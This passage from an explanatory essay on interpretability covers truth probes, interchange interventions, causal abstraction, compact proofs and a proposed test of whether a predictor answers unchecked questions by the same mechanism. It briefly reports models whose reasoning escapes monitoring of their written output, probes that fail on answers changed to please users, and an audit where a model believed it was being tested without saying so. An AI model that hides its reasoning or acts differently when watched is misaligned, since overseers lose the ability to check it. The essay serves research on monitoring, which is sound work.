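| All topics but one (Bürger and colleagues) | The remaining topic | 94% correct |
| Ordinary and negated statements (Bürger and colleagues) | Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75% correct |
| Sums with two operations (Poulis and colleagues) | Sums with three operations | AUROC below 0.65 |
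| Counting in lists of two cities (Poulis and colleagues) | Counting in lists of five cities | AUROC 0.57 |
| Five types of truth (Ying and colleagues) | Answers changed to please a user | AUROC about 0.55 |

A probe can score low even when the network has the information. A probe trained directly on the lists of five cities reached 0.82, so the network represented the answer to some extent, but along another direction. The models Poulis and colleagues tested were small, and their probes read only the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared probing methods on 16 models and also found that two-way probes of the last token generalized poorly. Results were better in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), where probes trained on simple facts generally scored higher on a broad exam than probes trained on questions from that exam.

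Ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make probes even worse at classifying answers that please a user. In the 70B model, probes trained on the other types of truth scored 0.74 on these answers before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their material together, it did well on every type, so a general direction exists. But that training needed labelled examples of every type, and nobody has labels for questions that nobody can check.

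Even a probe that worked on every labelled example might be detecting something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their probes might be detecting what people commonly believe. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a signal can arise. In the training text for the paper's one-layer model, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so telling them apart from false ones helps the model predict what comes next. A signal learned this way may mark the kind of statement that reliable writers make, in which case it would be wrong on any subject where those writers are all wrong.

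A probe may also read a signal that the network doesn't use. Ying and colleagues shifted the model's activations along the directions they had found. Shifting them along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction was the most uniform signal, but it therefore wasn't the one that produced the answers.

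### Swapping a value between two questions

Interventions test whether a network uses a value. Suppose a network answers questions about two gauges, A and B, each of which is faulty on 10% of days and always reads "high" on those days. The river is high on 20% of days at A and on 40% at B. One hypothesis is that the network first calculates the overall chance of a "high" reading, which is 28% at A and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46% at B. On this hypothesis, the network reports that number when asked about the readings and divides by it when asked about the river.

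Researchers ask the network how often gauge B will read "high", which is a checked query, and save the activations that seem to hold the 46%. Then they ask how likely a high river is at A after a "high" reading, which nobody can check. While the network works on this, they overwrite the matching activations with the saved ones. The proposal predicts a particular wrong answer:

| What the network does | Answer about the river at A |
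|---|---|
| Uses the swapped value as proposed | 0.2 / 0.46 ≈ 43% |
| Ignores the swapped value | 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 71% |
| Takes over everything about B | 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 87% |

An answer of 43% is good evidence that both questions depend on the same internal value. The swap should also work in reverse. If researchers copy the value from the question about the river at A into the question about gauge B's readings, the answer should drop from 46% to 28%.

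This is an *interchange intervention*. It is especially useful here because nobody has to know whether the river was high. Researchers can use the proposal to predict how the answer should change, then compare that prediction with the network's output on any query.

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*. A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. Researchers measure how closely the two match by the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

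Marks and Tegmark performed a swap of this kind. They gave Llama 2 13B the statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Swapping in three groups of activations pushed the model towards "true". One group probably represents the name of the city and another the final answer. The third is at the end of the statement and could represent whether the whole statement is true.

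They then added a probe's direction to this third group while the model read false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. In the 13B model, two probes trained on the same statements about cities scored 0.33 and 0.85, although they were about equally good at classifying the Spanish statements. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much its direction affects the model's answers. A direction from a probe trained only on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although that probe was poor at recognising truth. So changing the model's answers doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, and a test needs rival explanations that predict different answers.

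Like the office with the wrong fault rate, a network can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the river.

### Proving a result from the weights

The next query could be different no matter how many swaps researchers try, but a proof could cover every query of a given kind. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called *compact proofs*, in which researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works. The verifier returns a level of accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach on a given set of inputs.

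The simplest verifier runs the network on every input without using the explanation. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes 10 billion runs if the inputs are lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 99. An explanation lets the verifier check many lists at once. If the network finds the largest number because larger numbers always get more attention, the verifier can check that pattern once for each pair of numbers instead of once for each list.

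*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on single-layer, attention-only transformers that had learned to find the largest of several numbers. The researchers wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. The guaranteed accuracy also measures how good an explanation is. It can be close to the real accuracy if the explanation is faithful, but the guarantee is weak if the explanation leaves a lot out, because the verifier has to assume the worst about the rest.

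The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 0.8, and each of an explanation's three steps leaves an unexplained remainder of up to 0.3. The remainders will usually partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for a total of 0.9, so it can't certify the answer. Large networks have many more steps. The paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which is close to what ARC's heuristic arguments provide. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

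A proof about the largest number in a list depends on a precise definition of the right answer, and some unchecked questions have one too. For a network that takes any rate of high rivers r and any fault rate f, a theorem might guarantee that the answer is always within 0.01 of r / (r + (1 − r) × f). That would establish uniformity without anyone observing the river. But nobody can write such a formula for whether the gauge keeper intends to falsify the log.

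### When explanations fit too easily

Researchers usually make a network easier to understand by simplifying it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what this loses. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, and kept some kinds of input out of training. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on these new kinds of input than on familiar ones, sometimes failing where the originals succeeded and sometimes doing better.

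Both errors can mislead researchers about uniformity. A direction may be active on unchecked queries even if it looks dispensable because it hardly varies on checked ones. Similarly, the weights for black corner pixels began to matter only when noise turned the corners grey. A simplified model that does better than the original would make a network seem more uniform than it is. So an explanation has to predict how the full network behaves on kinds of query that the researchers did not use to find the explanation.

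Several explanations may also fit a network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that passed the tests of causal abstraction. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the same network. For example, a network that detects when exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It would give the same answers if it instead checked whether only the first is on or only the second is.

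This is a smaller problem for showing uniformity than for fully understanding the network. Developers don't need to narrow the explanations to one if all the surviving ones predict the same behaviour on unchecked queries. If the explanations disagree there, researchers can look for a swap on which they predict different answers. If no such swap exists, the evidence doesn't settle whether the network is uniform.

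The most general challenge comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). It proves that for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, provided that a few conditions hold and the map can be of any complexity. The main condition is that the network's activations retain all the information in its input. The map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and choose new activations that lead the rest of the network to the required answer, so researchers would be attributing the map's computation to the network.

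The experiments show that this happens in practice. In one task, a network sees two pairs of items and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. With a complicated map, over 80% of swaps gave the predicted answer in a network that had never been trained. When the task was completing sentences about Mary and John, complicated maps reached 100% in untrained language models. These scores came from examples that the researchers hadn't used to fit the map, so testing a map on held-back examples of the same kind is not enough protection.

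The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't do much calculation themselves. In the same experiments, linear maps scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained language model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. This is somewhat reassuring, but most researchers have searched with linear tools, so they might have missed counterexamples.

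Some ambiguity remains even with linear maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can link the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every matching intervention, that agreement may not show where the network represents each variable.

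Another reply is to train networks that are easier to explain. In 2025 OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than in ordinary networks, and researchers could follow many of them from start to finish. Fewer connections allow fewer rival explanations. But sparse networks need far more computation to reach the same ability, and an explanation of one isn't evidence about an ordinary network, which may solve the task differently.

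### Where the field stands in late 2026

The largest groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand networks' mechanisms and now mostly works on safety research that can have an effect within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

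One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write has become a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tests of uniformity therefore matter more, because developers can't learn which mechanism a model used from a written explanation that omits most of the reasoning.

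The newer tools translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method in which one language model describes a set of activations and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They can therefore pick up things nobody thought to train a probe for. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description of what activations contain doesn't establish what the network does with them. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

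In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary work on a tool that more reliably identifies the intermediate values in a model's reasoning. In a test of uniformity, tools like this are most useful for finding candidate values to swap.

### A test for one predictor

Suppose a town wants to use a predictor that reads old letters and reports and estimates whether the river was high on a given day. For some days, engineers have independent measurements. For most days only the reports survive, so those queries are unchecked. The proposed explanation is that the network judges how reliable each writer is and then combines the reports by Bayes' rule, whether or not anyone measured the river. The town could test this as follows:

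1. **Fix the terms in advance.** The researchers write down the explanation, the rival explanations and the pass marks. They match measured and unmeasured days by period, wording and number of reports, so that these can't account for a difference. They also set aside the measured days on which the townspeople turned out to be wrong.
2. **Find the value.** Using only measured days, they train a linear map that locates the network's estimate of a writer's reliability.
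3. **Swap it both ways.** Suppose the river is high on 20% of days and a writer who is right 90% of the time reports a high river. The answer should be 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%. After a swap with a writer who is right 60% of the time, it should fall to 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%. The researchers do this with values from measured days on unmeasured ones, and the reverse.
4. **Remove it.** They replace the value with its average and compare how much the answers change on the two kinds of day.
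5. **Test the test.** They repeat the swaps on an untrained copy of the network, fitting a new map in the same way, and on a copy that they have trained to repeat the townspeople's opinion on unmeasured days.
6. **Look for a human simulator.** They locate the network's value for what the townspeople believed. On days when the documents reveal that the townspeople had been misled, they change that value and see whether the answer about the river follows. They also check the network's accuracy on the days set aside in step 1.

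| Test | Counts for uniformity | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps onto unmeasured days | Answers change as predicted | Answers stay the same or follow a rival explanation |
| Swaps onto measured days | Answers change as predicted | The value from unmeasured days has no effect or a different one |
| Removal | Similar changes on both kinds of day | Answers change mainly on measured days |

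If the swaps also work on the untrained copy, or fail to expose the copy with two mechanisms, the researchers should discard the results, whether or not they support a shared mechanism. If the answers follow the townspeople's mistaken beliefs on every kind of day, the network may use the same mechanism throughout, but that mechanism is a human simulator, so the town shouldn't rely on the network's answers.

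A perfect result is stronger evidence when it covers more swaps. If swaps failed on 1% of unmeasured days, a random sample of 300 would still all succeed about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 swaps. That is feasible because a computer can run them and nobody needs to find out what the river did.

If 95% of the swaps onto unmeasured days succeed, researchers should check whether the 5% that fail share a feature that can be recognised beforehand, such as reports in a second language. If they do, the town could rely on the measured days' record for the other queries, and repeat the swaps on a fresh sample to confirm that the feature separates the failures from the successes. If nobody can find a common feature, the network might use another mechanism on any unmeasured day, and the town would have to treat that 5% as a risk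 on every answer.
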